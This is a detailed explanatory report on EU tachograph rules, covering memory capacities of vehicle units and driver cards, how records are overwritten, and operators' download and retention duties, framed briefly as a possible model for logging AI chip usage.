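# Tachograph memory limits and download duties in EU road transport, and what they offer as a model for AI chip usage records

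## What is a tachograph, and who keeps its records?

A tachograph is a device in a truck or coach that records the vehicle's speed and distance, and whether the driver is driving, doing other work, available (roughly, waiting on call) or resting. EU law requires one in most heavy commercial vehicles so that inspectors can check whether drivers have kept to the limits on driving time and rested for long enough. EP Think Tank's *Towards new tachograph rules* (2014) put the number of EU trucks and buses with a tachograph at six million.

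The tachograph and the smart card that each driver carries have limited memory, and once either is full, new records overwrite the oldest. EU law therefore requires the operator (the company that runs the vehicle or employs the driver, called a "transport undertaking" in the legal texts) to copy the data at intervals and store the copies. Accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, would pose much the same problem if a government required them to log their own use, because a chip has little room for years of records.

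### What the records are for

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2006) sets the limits. A driver may drive for nine hours a day, or ten hours on up to two days a week. After four and a half hours of driving, the driver must take a break of at least 45 minutes, or one of 15 minutes and a later one of 30. Regular daily rest lasts at least 11 hours. Driving is also limited to 56 hours a week and 90 hours over any two consecutive weeks, so a driver who drives 56 hours in one week has 34 left for the next.

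The 90-hour fortnightly cap requires the most record-keeping. An officer who stops a truck can tell from a single day's record whether the driver took a break that morning, but to apply the cap, the officer needs records for every day of the past two weeks, possibly from several vehicles. According to the regulation's preamble, experience had shown that nobody could enforce the cap unless roadside checks covered the whole fortnight.

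The regulation's aims include road safety, working conditions and fair competition, and the last of these matters for the design of the equipment. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2135/98* (1998), which introduced the digital tachograph, attributed disregard for the rules to economic pressure and competition in haulage, and described fraud as unfair to drivers who obeyed. Drivers and employers can therefore both profit from a false record, so the law cannot simply trust either of them to write it.

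The 2006 regulation covers goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes, counting any trailer, and passenger vehicles built for more than nine people including the driver. Exemptions include bus services on regular routes of up to 50 kilometres, vehicles with a maximum authorised speed of 40 kilometres per hour or less, and the vehicles of fire services and armed forces. Member states may grant further exceptions on their own territory, such as for vehicles that collect milk from farms or move circus equipment.

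### The device and its four cards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) defines the parts of a tachograph. A motion sensor connected to the gearbox supplies the signal for speed and distance. The vehicle unit, the main box, contains the processor, data memory, a clock, a printer, a display and two card slots, one for the driver and one for a co-driver. Camera di Commercio's *The tachograph*, a guide from an Italian chamber of commerce, compares the vehicle unit to a car radio.

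The driver card is a personal smart card that carries the driver's activity records from vehicle to vehicle. The driver inserts it before setting off and normally leaves it in the slot until the end of the daily working period. An authority in the driver's country of residence issues the card for up to five years. Nobody may hold two valid cards, because a driver with two could split one illegally long day into two that each looked lawful. Before issuing a card, the authority must check the other member states' registers electronically for an existing one.

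The vehicle unit and the driver card hold overlapping records. The unit stays with the vehicle and stores what happened in it, whoever was driving, while the card stores one driver's work across every vehicle they drove. Three more types of card give other people access to the system.

| Card | Who holds it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Driver card | One named driver | Recording of that driver's activities |
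| Company card | The operator | Display, printing and download of the data that this operator has locked |
| Workshop card | Designated staff of an approved workshop or fitter, or of a tachograph or vehicle manufacturer | Activation, testing and calibration, and downloads |
| Control card | A national inspection authority | Reading, printing and download of data from the vehicle unit and driver cards |

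The lock in the company card's row protects an operator's data when a truck changes hands. Each operator locks the data from its own period of use, and its card opens only those data, so a company that buys a used truck does not get the previous owner's records. This follows a principle in the 1998 regulation that drivers and companies should see only the data relevant to their own activities.

The vehicle unit's mode of operation depends on which cards are inserted. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) specifies four modes: operational, company, calibration and control. With no card or only driver cards inserted, the unit stays in operational mode. A control card normally switches it to control mode and a workshop card to calibration mode. If any two of the control, workshop and company cards are inserted together, the unit returns to operational mode, so an inspector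 and a mechanic cannot combine their access rights in a single session.

People outside the operator's business provide much of the protection against tampering. Under Regulation 165/2014, a manufacturer must obtain type-approval, a member state's certification of the design, before selling a tachograph, and the application must include a security certificate from a recognised body. Only approved fitters, workshops and vehicle manufacturers may install or repair the device. They seal it, including the connection between the motion sensor and the gearbox, and an approved workshop inspects it at least every two years. The workshops are a weak point because operators are their customers, so member states must guard against conflicts of interest and carry out unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of approved fitters and workshops each year.

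These measures protect some parts of the record better than others. The motion sensor gives independent evidence of whether the vehicle is moving. When the truck is parked, the record of whether the driver is resting or doing paperwork depends on which activity the driver has selected. Drivers also enter by hand what they did while away from the vehicle. The equipment cannot measure these activities, but an inspector can compare the entries with other evidence.

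### From paper sheets to smart tachographs

The EU's predecessor first required recording equipment in a 1970 regulation. *Council Regulation (EEC) No 3821/85* (1985) replaced that act and set the rules for the analogue tachograph. In this device, a clock moves a paper record sheet, usually a disc, while a stylus draws traces of speed, distance and activity. Opening the case leaves a mark on the sheet. The sheets belonged to individual drivers. Operators had to keep them for at least a year after use, so companies were already storing these records before tachographs became digital.

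Paper records had two weaknesses. First, it was difficult to add up a fortnight's records from separate daily sheets. According to the 1998 regulation, the driver kept only the current week's sheets and the one for the last day of the previous week in the cab. Second, the sheets were open to fraud. Camera di Commercio reports about 70,000 frauds or attempted frauds among one million vehicles checked in 2002, or 7%, but doesn't say how the inspectors chose the vehicles or what they counted as an attempt. To address these weaknesses, the Council chose an electronic memory in the vehicle together with a personal card. The first compulsory installations came almost eight years after that decision.

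The dates below come from the *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants, 2023). Enforcement, trade union and industry bodies wrote this non-binding guidance with a consultancy under a Commission contract.

| Equipment | Compulsory in new vehicles from | Replacement deadline for vehicles in international transport |
|---|---|---|
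| Analogue | 1986 | 31 December 2024 |
| Digital, first generation | 1 May 2006 | 31 December 2024 |
| Smart, version 1 | 15 June 2019 | 18 August 2025 |
| Smart, version 2 | 21 August 2023 | None |

The first generation went through three versions, with new ones in October 2011 and October 2012. The replacement deadlines apply only to vehicles that work across borders, so trucks that stay in one country can still have older equipment, and inspectors have to be able to read all of it.

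"Smart" refers mainly to two additions, a satellite receiver and a short-range radio link. The receiver lets the tachograph record the vehicle's position at the start and end of the daily working period and after every three hours of accumulated driving. The radio link lets officers check a passing truck for signs of problems such as a sensor fault, a power interruption or driving without a valid card. Under Regulation 165/2014, officers may use the link only to choose which vehicles to stop. A remote reading cannot trigger an automatic fine, and officers must delete the data within three hours unless the data indicate possible manipulation or misuse.

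Version 2 also records border crossings automatically, and records the vehicle's position when the driver signals loading or unloading. Its radio link transmits driving times as well as faults. The specification requires authenticated satellite signals, which are harder to fake, but the Galileo service that provides them was not yet operational in August 2023. The first version 2 devices therefore went into vehicles without this function, and a workshop had to add it later.

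The most recent change, on 1 July 2026, extended the tachograph requirement to vans between 2.5 and 3.5 tonnes on international journeys for hire or reward, according to the European Commission's *Tachograph* page. Fleetpoint's trade press article *Tachograph rules change* confirms that the rule has taken effect. The European Labour Authority's notice *Driving and rest rules and compulsory tachographs apply to light commercial vehicles* adds that the rules cover cabotage, which is haulage within one country by an operator from another. Vans on other domestic work are not covered.

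These vans need the version 2 device whatever their registration date. Operators have complained that installation and lost working time can cost several thousand pounds per vehicle, Fleetpoint reports. According to Trans.info, a transport news site, a trailer's weight counts towards the threshold, so a passenger car towing a heavy trailer on a commercial job may need a tachograph, while some tradespeople carrying their own tools and materials do not.

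### Which act does what

Four acts matter for how the data is stored and copied. Regulation 561/2006 sets the driving limits, and its Article 10(5) requires operators to download the data from the vehicle unit and the driver card and to keep the copies for at least 12 months after recording. The article leaves the maximum time between downloads to the Commission, which set it in Regulation (EU) No 581/2010.

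Regulation 165/2014 governs tachographs and their use, including type-approval, workshops and cards, the records that drivers must be able to show, and the powers of inspectors. It defines a download as copying data together with their digital signature, without altering or deleting anything in the original memory. The technical specification for smart tachographs is in Annex IC to Implementing Regulation 2016/799.

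The 2006 text applies the download duty to devices that comply with Annex IB of Regulation 3821/85, the specification for first-generation digital tachographs. Regulation 165/2014 repealed Regulation 3821/85 but provides that references to it count as references to the new regulation, which is presumably why the duty also covers smart tachographs.

Responsibility for the archive has also shifted. The 1998 regulation required member states to ensure that the data could be made available for at least 365 days, even if the device was sold or scrapped. The 2006 regulation put a matching duty on operators, who have the vehicles and employ the drivers.

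### The path of one day's record

A driver might use one truck in the morning and another in the afternoon, both belonging to the same operator. At the start of the day, the driver inserts the card and enters any work done since the last session. The vehicle unit then stores each activity change in its own memory and on the card. At midday the driver takes the card to the second truck. By evening, the first vehicle unit holds the morning's records, the second holds the afternoon's, and the card holds the whole day's.

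An officer who stops the second truck that evening can insert a control card and read both the vehicle unit and the driver card. The driver card is more useful here because it also covers the hours in the first truck. The driver must be able to produce it on request, along with any printouts and handwritten records from that day and the previous 56 days.

The operator then has to download the data from both vehicle units and the card before the legal intervals run out (28 days for the card). This gives it three signed files that record the same day twice, once by vehicle and once by driver. If the second truck had belonged to another company, the driver would have had to give each company enough information to meet its own obligations. Drivers may also ask for copies of the data from their cards.

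The operator then keeps the files. Article 10(5) requires it to make them accessible from its premises when an inspector asks, but not to send them to any authority. An inspector who visits ten months later can compare the card file with the two vehicle files to find hours missing from one or the other. By then the driver card may well have overwritten that day's records, so unless an officer downloaded the data at the roadside, the check depends on what the operator copied and what the vehicle units still hold.

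## How much can the vehicle unit and the driver card hold?

Annex IC, the technical specification for smart tachographs, requires a vehicle unit to hold at least 365 days of driver activity and a driver card to hold at least 28 days, or 56 if the card follows the newest version of the specification. In practice, each device has space for a certain number of entries, whatever their age, and the specification converts entries into days by assuming how many an average day produces. The vehicle unit in a lightly used truck may therefore hold more than two years of activity, while a busy driver's card can start losing data before its nominal 28 days are up.

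### A year of records in the vehicle unit

The European Commission defines an average day in a vehicle as at least six drivers or co-drivers, six cycles of card insertion and withdrawal, and 256 activity changes. Over 365 days that comes to 2,190 cycles and 93,440 activity changes. Smart tachographs also store positions. The specification assumes 18 a day, or 6,570 a year: six where a daily working period begins, six where one ends, and six where accumulated driving time reaches a multiple of three hours.

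Six drivers a day is a lot for one truck, so most vehicles have spare memory. A truck with one driver who makes 93 activity changes a day, the figure Annex IC uses for an average driver, would take about 1,000 days to fill the minimum space for those changes. A truck that runs around the clock with three busy drivers, each making 140 changes a day, would fill it in about 222 days. The operator must download the vehicle unit's data at least every 90 days, so a truck would lose activity data between downloads only if it averaged more than 1,000 changes a day.

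An activity change entry shows the slot, whether a card was in it, whether the driver was alone or part of a crew, the activity, and the date and time. The entry for a card insertion is much longer and includes the holder's name and card number, the time and odometer reading at insertion and withdrawal, and the registration number of the vehicle in which the driver last used the card. An inspector at an operator's premises can use that last detail to look for a second vehicle that the operator hasn't mentioned.

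Only the driver card stores the activities that drivers enter by hand. The vehicle unit stores just a flag showing whether the driver made any manual entries when inserting the card, so it is not a full backup. If a driver spends the morning loading at a depot and enters those hours later, but the card overwrites them before anyone downloads it, the operator cannot recover them from the vehicle.

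### Overwriting, and the entries with their own space

When the space for activity changes is full, each new entry replaces the oldest. Annex IC does not include a full memory among the events and faults that the tachograph must warn the driver about, so overwriting can begin without anyone noticing.

This rule works well for routine data, but if all entries shared one queue, the frequent ones would soon push out the rare ones. Annex IC therefore gives each category its own space, and several categories have their own rules about what to keep.

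| Data | What the vehicle unit keeps |
|---|---|
| Activity changes, card insertions, positions | At least 365 average days |
| Odometer reading at midnight | At least 365 calendar days |
| Detailed speed | One value per second for at least the last 24 hours of movement |
| Insertion of a non-valid card, card conflict | The 10 most recent |
| Security breach attempts | The 10 most recent of each type |
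| Power interruptions, motion data errors, driving without an appropriate card | The longest on each of the last 10 days with such an event, and the 5 longest in the last 365 days |
| Speeding | The most serious on each of the last 10 days with such an event, the 5 most serious in the last 365 days, and the first after the last calibration |
| Calibrations | The 20 most recent, and certain early ones |
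| Clock adjustments by a workshop, outside a regular calibration | The most recent and the 5 largest |
| Inspections by officers | The 20 most recent |
| Downloads by an operator or workshop | The most recent only |

Calibration records show why the separate spaces matter. A workshop calibrates the device by setting the values that convert the motion sensor's signal into distance and speed, so a wrong value distorts every later reading. Workshop inspections can be two years apart, so if all records shared a single queue that held one year of data, the last calibration record could disappear a year before the next inspection. In a separate space, activity changes can never overwrite it. If a workshop calibrated the device only at its two-yearly inspections, the 20 most recent records would go back 38 years, longer than most trucks last.

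Each calibration record names the workshop and its card, and gives the old and new odometer and clock values. The vehicle unit also keeps its first calibration and the first one in its current vehicle. When several calibrations take place on one day, it stores only the first and the last, so that day's calibrations cannot fill the list.

The rules for storing events have to work even when someone wants to remove evidence. The European Commission defines an event as an abnormal operation that may result from a fraud attempt. Suppose a driver cuts the power to the tachograph for three hours to hide some driving, then causes dozens of short interruptions to push the long one out of memory. If the device kept only the 10 most recent interruptions, ten short ones would be enough. Under the actual rule, all the interruptions on one day share a single record, which describes the longest and gives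 the number of others. The three-hour interruption can also be stored as one of the five longest of the past year, in which case only longer, more suspicious interruptions could displace it before the year is out.

The device doesn't rank every category of event by severity. For security breach attempts, it keeps the 10 most recent of each type, so an eleventh attempt of the same type removes the first. Someone who could trigger the same alarm repeatedly could therefore remove all the earlier records of that type, but not those of other types. There may be no obvious way to rank these attempts by severity, since a one-second attempt can matter as much as an hour-long one.

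The vehicle unit records a lot of detailed speed data, but inspectors rarely need it. A speed in whole kilometres per hour fits in one byte, so at one reading per second, 24 hours of movement takes 86,400 bytes. A truck that moves for nine hours a day fills that space in less than three working days. Keeping a year of speed data, at 250 working days, would take about 8.1 million bytes, compared with 186,880 for the year's activity changes at two bytes each. According to the European Commission, the speed file may not be necessary for checking driving and rest times but can serve other purposes, such as accident investigation. A file that covers a few days is enough for an investigator who needs the final minutes before a crash, provided that somebody downloads it before the truck goes back to work.

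The vehicle unit stores the 255 most recent company locks, the markers that separate one operator's data from another's. If a lock drops off that list, the unit treats the data it covered as unlocked. The unit also keeps a record of only the last download by an operator or workshop, so an inspector can see when that download took place but cannot tell from that entry whether earlier ones were on time.

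### What the older driver card holds

"Older" here means the cards for first-generation digital tachographs and for version 1 of the smart tachograph. The European Commission requires these cards to hold at least 28 days of activity at an average of 93 changes a day. That comes to 2,604 changes, less than 3% of the vehicle unit's minimum.

A smart card of this version contains two separate applications. First-generation vehicle units can use only one of them, while smart units write the same session to both. The second application lets the card work in both old and new trucks, but it doesn't add any days of records because much of the data is stored twice.

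A "day" on the card is a calendar day in Coordinated Universal Time on which the driver used the card or for which the driver entered activities by hand. A day off with no entries takes no space, so drivers who work five days a week have some extra margin, which the arithmetic below takes into account.

Other kinds of record on the card have separate limits, which a driver can reach while the activity file still has room. The older card must hold at least 84 records of vehicles used, or three a day for 28 days. Each record covers one period of use of one vehicle on one calendar day, so a shift that runs past midnight takes up two. A driver who moves between six vehicles a day fills this list in 14 days on a card with the minimum capacity. After that, the older activity changes remain on the card, but the list no longer shows which vehicle they belong to, and the entries themselves do not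 identify it.

The older card has a simpler rule for storing events than the vehicle unit. It keeps the six most recent events and the 12 most recent faults of each type, regardless of length. A driver could therefore remove a long power interruption from the card by causing six short ones. The vehicle unit would still list the long one among its five longest, which is one reason for an inspector to read both devices. The card also records only the latest inspection and the latest ordinary download.

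### From activity changes to bytes

The European Commission sets out the format of each entry in the data dictionary, which is Appendix 1 to Annex IC. An activity change takes two bytes, or 16 bits. For a change while the card is in the tachograph, the bits have these meanings:

| Number of bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Driver or co-driver slot |
| 1 | Driving alone or in a crew |
| 1 | Card inserted or not |
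| 2 | Rest, availability, other work or driving |
| 11 | Minutes since midnight |

Eleven bits give 2,048 values, enough for the 1,440 minutes in a day. If a driver sets off alone at 08:15, the time is minute 495 and the whole entry is 0001100111101111. The entry contains no end time, because the next change marks the end of the activity, and no date, because all the changes for one day share a header that gives the date.

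The header has five fields. They are the length of the previous day's record, the length of the current one, the date, a counter that goes up by one for each day recorded, and the distance travelled that day. The date takes four bytes and each of the other fields takes two, which makes 12. The minimum size of the card's activity file follows from this:

28 × (12 + 2 × 93) = 28 × 198 = 5,544 bytes

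This matches the lower limit in Appendix 2, which describes the structure of the cards. At this size, the headers take up 336 bytes, or about 6% of the file.

The card fills the file in a loop. It writes each new day after the previous one, and when it reaches the end of the file it continues from the first byte, even if that splits an entry in two. Before new data overwrites any of the oldest day, the card's pointer to the oldest complete record moves forward to the next day. Overwriting even a few bytes of a day therefore removes the whole day from the readable record.

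The daily counter makes the loss detectable. If one download ends with day 412 on the counter and the next begins with day 415, two recorded days are missing from the operator's files, even though each file is complete and correctly signed. A gap in the dates alone could mean that the driver was on holiday, but the counter advances only on days with a record, so anyone checking the archive can tell time off from lost data.

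### When a 28-day card runs out early

A driver on a delivery round can make more than 93 changes a day. Each stop normally produces two, one from driving to other work and one back to driving, so 70 stops mean about 140 changes. A day like this takes 12 + 2 × 140 = 292 bytes. The minimum file holds 18 such days, with 288 bytes left over. On the nineteenth day, the 139th change no longer fits, and the first day drops out of the record.

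The figure of nineteen days assumes that the driver works every day, which the rules on weekly rest do not allow, so a realistic calculation has to include days off. A day off takes 14 bytes if the driver enters the rest by hand afterwards. These bytes hold the header and one entry for the driver's status at midnight. The table shows the day on which overwriting begins for a driver with 140 changes per working day, for the smallest and largest activity files that Appendix 2 permits on the older card.

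| Working pattern | 5,544-byte file | 13,776-byte file |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Day 19 | Day 48 |
| Six days a week | Day 22 | Day 54 |
| Five days a week | Day 25 | Day 65 |

With the small file, all three patterns lose data before day 28, the legal deadline for the next download. If an operator downloads the card on that day, the first two days of the period will be missing for the five-day driver and several days for the six-day driver. In both cases, the operator has met the deadline and still has an incomplete archive.

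For a driver who works five days a week, the minimum file lasts the full 28 days with up to about 129 activity changes per working day. Most long-distance drivers stop only a few times a day and should stay well under that limit. Drivers who make many short stops, such as on parcel rounds or refuse collection, may exceed it where their work falls under the tachograph rules. The data dictionary permits up to 1,440 changes in a day, one per minute, and the minimum file could not hold two such days.

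The larger file removes this problem for almost everyone. Its 13,776 bytes hold 28 days of records at 240 changes a day (28 × (12 + 2 × 240)). Annex IC sets only minimum capacities for the older card and requires the card to report its actual capacity to the vehicle unit, so two valid cards that look the same can differ in capacity by a factor of about two and a half. An operator with busy drivers would do better to check their cards' capacity, or download the cards more often, than to rely on the 28 days in the specification.

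### The 56-day card

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1228 rewrote parts of Annex IC for version 2 of the smart tachograph. The new driver card must hold 6,552 activity changes, enough for 56 days at an average of 117 a day. The 56 days match the period that drivers must be able to account for at the roadside.

The change is in the current text of Annex IC, in the consolidated version of the European Commission's regulation dated 21 August 2023. Copies of Annex IC on the UK government's legislation website still give the older 28-day figure, so readers who use them will underestimate the capacity of a new card.

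The new requirement is 56 × (12 + 2 × 117) = 13,776 bytes, which was the largest size a manufacturer could choose for the older card. An older card with a file of that size can therefore hold as much activity data as a new card, although it has no space for the new kinds of record. The table compares the older card's minimums for smart tachographs with the new requirements.

| Record on the driver card | Older card, minimum | Version 2 card |
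|---|---|---|
| Driver activity | 28 days at 93 changes | 56 days at 117 changes |
| Vehicles used | 84 | 200 |
| Positions after three hours of accumulated driving | 252 | 336 |
| Events of each type | 6 | 12 |
| Faults of each type | 12 | 24 |
| Border crossings | None | 1,120 |
| Loading and unloading operations | None | 1,624 |

Not all of these rows grew in proportion to the number of days. The space for three-hour positions fell from nine a day to six. That should still be enough, because a driver alone in one vehicle, driving for the maximum of ten hours, can pass at most four such points. The list of vehicles rose from three a day to about three and a half. The driver who moves between six vehicles a day would fill it in 33 working days, well before the activity file is full.

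The card has space for 29 loading and unloading operations a day. If the driver on the 70-stop round signalled an unloading operation at every stop, that list would be full after about 23 working days. The card would then lose the positions of the earliest deliveries while keeping the driver's hours.

Fifty-six days is an average, as 28 was. The driver with 140 changes a day and a six-day week would begin to overwrite the new card's activity file on day 54. That leaves plenty of time for a download every 28 days, but an officer who reads the card at the roadside on day 56 would find the earliest days missing. With a five-day week, the same driver's records would last until day 65.

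Older cards issued just before version 2 arrived in August 2023 can stay in use until August 2028, when their five-year validity ends. Until then, two drivers in identical new trucks may carry cards that hold very different amounts of history, because a new vehicle unit does not enlarge the card's memory.

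## How often must the data be copied off, and how is it done?

An operator must download each vehicle unit at least every 90 days and each driver card at least every 28 days. A download may be due sooner if a vehicle is sold, a driver resigns, a fault occurs or a driver is unusually busy. If a vehicle unit has a year of memory, the operator can miss three downloads in a row without losing any uncopied data, but missing even one download from an older driver card loses some.

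### The two limits

Both limits come from *Commission Regulation (EU) No 581/2010* (2010), a one-page act that has applied since 30 September 2010. It covers "relevant data", which means everything the digital tachograph records except detailed speed. According to the preamble, the European Commission defined relevant data to reduce the burden on operators. Inspectors lose little from the exception, because a vehicle unit can overwrite its speed data within days, long before a 90-day download.

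The regulation also requires operators to download the data "in such a way that no data is lost". This obligation is separate from the time limits, so if a busy driver's card starts to overwrite data on day 25, the operator cannot wait until day 28. The parent regulation, the European Union's Regulation 561/2006, similarly requires more frequent downloads where the operator needs them to capture all the work done by or for it.

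Under that parent duty, each member state sets its own download intervals, up to the Commission's maximums. The UK, for example, required a shorter interval for vehicle units until 2015.

No change to either limit appears to be pending. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists Regulation 581/2010 as in force. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend Regulation 561/2006 and three other acts, but its title does not include Regulation 581/2010. The tachograph changes in that package concern electric vans and motor caravans, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

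### Which days count?

According to Recital 3 in the preamble to Regulation 581/2010, only days with a recorded activity should count towards the maximum periods. The article itself sets those periods at 90 days and 28 days without this qualification. A recital can help a court interpret an article, but it does not create a rule.

The download deadlines fall later if the limits mean working days rather than calendar days. A driver who starts on a Monday and works five days a week reaches the 28th working day on calendar day 38. A truck used on the same schedule reaches its 90th working day on calendar day 124.

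Counting this way makes some sense, because only activity fills the memory. But the recital leaves open whether a rest day counts. Rest is one of the four activities in Annex IC, so a driver who enters weekend rest by hand has arguably recorded an activity on both Saturday and Sunday. If so, every calendar day counts for that driver.

If rest days do not count toward the download deadline, the smallest driver cards can run out of space. Suppose a 38-day period contains 28 working days, each with 93 activity changes. Those working days would exactly fill the 5,544-byte activity file. The ten rest days, with manual entries, would need another 140 bytes, so the card would overwrite its first day by the time the download was due. The no-loss condition would then require an earlier download, whatever the recital means.

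Practice may differ between countries. The UK counts calendar days once the period has started. The European Commission has discussed guidance notes on Regulation 561/2006 with the member states, but the first four deal with other subjects. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the recital authoritatively. An operator that counts calendar days complies under either reading, but makes some extra downloads.

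### How the UK starts and stops the clock

The Transport Act 1968 of the UK, which has since left the EU, shows how a national statute turns a maximum interval into actual dates. Section 97D sets a "download period" of up to 90 days for vehicle units. An operator that controls the vehicle throughout the period and uses it at least once must download the unit's data before the period ends. Any download ends the period early, and the next period depends on when the operator uses the vehicle again.

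Suppose an operator downloads a truck's data on 1 March. If it uses the truck at any time in the next 90 days, the new period runs from 2 March and the next download is due by 30 May. If the truck stands idle for all 90 days, the new period begins only when the operator next uses it.

Under this rule, if the operator first uses the truck on 30 May, the last of the 90 days, it must download the data that day. If it first uses the truck on 31 May, a new 90-day period begins and the deadline moves to 28 August. No data is at risk in either case because the truck was parked all spring, but a scheduling system has to apply the rule correctly.

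Section 97E has a simpler rule for driver cards, under which the 28 days start on the first day that the driver drives for the operator after the last download. Leave therefore counts towards the 28 days only if the driver has driven for the operator since that download. If the operator downloads a card on 1 June and the driver next drives on 23 June, the deadline is 20 July. If the driver instead drives on 2 June and then goes away for three weeks, the deadline is 29 June.

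Both download periods can start as late as the first use after a download, but from then on idle days count like any others, so neither period follows recital 3 closely.

The statute also puts the no-loss condition into practice by requiring an operator to download the data without delay whenever it can reasonably foresee that the vehicle unit or the card is about to erase them in normal use. An operator that knows how many stops a busy driver makes and how much the card holds can estimate when overwriting will begin, so it would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the loss.

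The UK limit for vehicle units used to be 56 days. *The Passenger and Goods Vehicles (Recording Equipment) (Downloading of Data) Regulations 2015* (2015) raised it to 90 days from 6 April 2015, to take account of the EU maximum, and left the rest of the timetable unchanged. The UK had kept its shorter interval for four and a half years after the EU maximum took effect. An operator that always waits until the last day downloads each truck's data about six and a half times a year under a 56-day limit, and about four times under a 90-day limit.

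### A download, step by step

Downloading a vehicle unit's memory over the cable requires the right kind of card in a slot, which for the operator is the company card. The unit checks that the card is valid, reads the company's number from it and switches to company mode. The operator can then download driver data from periods that it has locked and periods that nobody has locked. With no card inserted, the unit gives out driver data for only the current day and the previous eight, under the European Commission's rules for each mode.

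The operator's employee then connects a computer or a dedicated download device to the unit. The connection starts at 9,600 baud, very slow by modern standards, and the computer can raise it to up to 115,200. Appendix 7 to the European Commission's Annex IC lists the types of data that the computer can request from a smart vehicle unit.

| Request | What the unit sends |
|---|---|
| Overview | Security certificates, vehicle identity, current time, earliest and latest dates available, last company download, company locks, past inspections |
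| Activities of one date | Odometer reading at the end of the day, card sessions, activity changes, places and positions |
| Events and faults | All stored events and faults, speeding, clock adjustments by workshops |
| Detailed speed | One value per second |
| Technical data | Calibrations, motion sensor and satellite receiver pairings, cards used |

Every session must include the overview, because it contains the certificates needed to check the file later. It also helps the employee choose what to download next. The computer requests activities one calendar day at a time, so a 90-day download takes 90 requests, though software normally sends them automatically. Detailed speed has its own request, so it is easy to leave out.

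The vehicle unit splits long answers into numbered blocks of up to 255 bytes, each with a checksum. If a block arrives damaged, the computer can request it again, up to three transmissions in total. The checksum is the sum of the bytes, cut down to a single byte. It catches errors on the cable, but anyone who altered the data could easily calculate a new one.

A digital signature protects the data against alteration. The vehicle unit uses a secret key to produce a signature that matches only that set of data. To check it, an inspector's software needs a European public key from an independent, trusted source. With this key, the software can verify the member state's certificate in the file, then the vehicle unit's certificate, and finally the signature. If somebody has changed one entry from driving to rest, the final check fails.

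Each day's activities have a separate signature. An operator could not edit Tuesday's records without detection, but could leave Tuesday out of the file without invalidating the signatures for Monday and Wednesday. Odometer readings can help reveal the omission. If the reading at Wednesday's first card insertion is 600 kilometres higher than the one at the end of Monday, the truck must have moved in between. An inspector can also download the missing day from the vehicle unit if the unit has not overwritten it.

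Downloading a driver card requires only a computer with a suitable card reader. It doesn't require a company card, because the driver card and the reader do not authenticate each other. The driver card calculates a digest of each protected file and signs the digest. The activity file has one signature for the whole period it covers, so removing a single day invalidates the signature. The computer can also read the card through the vehicle unit while the card is in the unit's slot.

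### What a download leaves behind

The vehicle unit and the driver card each record only their latest ordinary download. The unit's entry names the company or workshop, while the driver card's gives just the date and time. Since the card does not authenticate the reader, this date is weak evidence that the operator has a usable copy.

The company card keeps a longer history. According to the European Commission, it must have room for at least 230 entries, each with the date, the type of activity, the vehicle and the period downloaded. An operator could use this list to show that earlier downloads were on time. An operator that downloads data from each of 50 trucks every 90 days makes about 203 entries a year, so the minimum space covers a little over a year. Locks and card downloads also use entries and shorten this history, but an operator can have several company cards.

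A download must not alter or delete the original data, and driver activity data must also be preserved when a manufacturer upgrades the vehicle unit's software. If downloading cleared the memory, an operator could destroy evidence by downloading it and then losing the file, and a failed transfer could destroy the only copy. Because the data stay on the device after a download, the operator, an inspector and a workshop can each take a copy, and an inspector can compare the operator's file with the data on the device.

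A download doesn't free any memory, and a full device overwrites its oldest records whether or not anyone has copied them. The specification has no step in which the operator's computer confirms that it has stored the file safely and the vehicle unit then frees the space, so the operator has to keep track of what it has copied.

### Remote downloads

Manufacturers can also choose to include a remote download function in the vehicle unit. It works in any mode of operation, so an operator can download a truck's data while the driver is using the truck. The operator must authenticate itself over the remote connection and then has the same access as in company mode. Remote downloads do not require the driver's consent, although sending personal data to other devices in the cab through the optional interface does. According to the European Commission, this is because company card access rights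 already control remote downloads.

Remote downloading removes the most awkward part of the job for operators whose trucks spend weeks away from the depot, which is getting the truck, the company card and the download device to the same place before the deadline. The IRU, a road transport industry body, accepts that manual systems can work if operators track the deadlines and store the files correctly, but argues that automated remote downloads reduce paperwork and the risk of missing a deadline. Its reasoning is plausible but not neutral, because it is also recommending a simple tool to smaller operators. Remote downloading still needs a working connection, and it can read a driver card only while the card is in the vehicle unit.

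### When a truck or driver changes hands

Company locks separate one operator's data from another's. Each lock has a start time, an end time and the number of the company card that set it. The European Commission allows operators to open and close locks only in real time, so nobody can backdate one. Only the company that opened a lock can close it, except that it closes automatically when a new company opens its own. The amended 1985 regulation of the Council of the European Communities provides for the same kind of lock in first-generation digital tachographs.

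Problems arise when nobody updates the lock, for example after a company buys a used truck. Until the buyer inserts its own company card and sets a lock, its drivers' records fall under the seller's lock, and the buyer cannot download them. Samsara's *Troubleshoot Tachograph Company Card Locking*, a fleet technology vendor's support page, warns that downloads can then fail or come back incomplete. In some cases no error appears, and the operator finds out only when data is missing from its compliance reports.

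Setting the right lock fixes the problem only for future records. To recover earlier records, the buyer would have to ask the seller, whose card still opens them, or a workshop, which can read them because the restriction applies only in company mode. The mistake also gives the seller access to personal data about drivers it has never employed.

In the UK, section 97D requires an operator to download all relevant data immediately before it transfers control of a vehicle. Control means the power to decide who may drive the vehicle, when and for what purpose. A company that hires a truck for two weeks normally has that power, so it must download the data before returning the truck, even though the 90-day limit is still far off. The seller of a truck has the same duty. It makes sense for the seller to download the data and then close its lock, and for the buyer to open a new lock before the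 first trip.

Drivers take their driver cards with them when they leave a company. UK law requires the operator to download the card immediately before the driver stops working for it, even if the driver is not an employee. An operator that uses an agency driver for one day therefore needs to download the card that evening.

If a vehicle unit breaks down or a workshop removes it for good, UK operators must download the data without delay, unless the fault makes this impossible. A removed unit keeps its records for a time, since the European Commission requires the memory to survive for up to 12 months without external power, at least under test conditions. A vehicle unit can consist of several boxes, but the Commission's definition places the memory in the main one, so replacing a separate satellite receiver does not remove the records.

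Workshops must be able to download the data from a unit and give them to the operator. If they cannot do so even after a repair, they issue a "certificate of data un-downloadability" and keep a copy for at least two years. The certificate explains the gap in the operator's files. Because it comes from an approved third party, an operator can't simply claim that a device was faulty.

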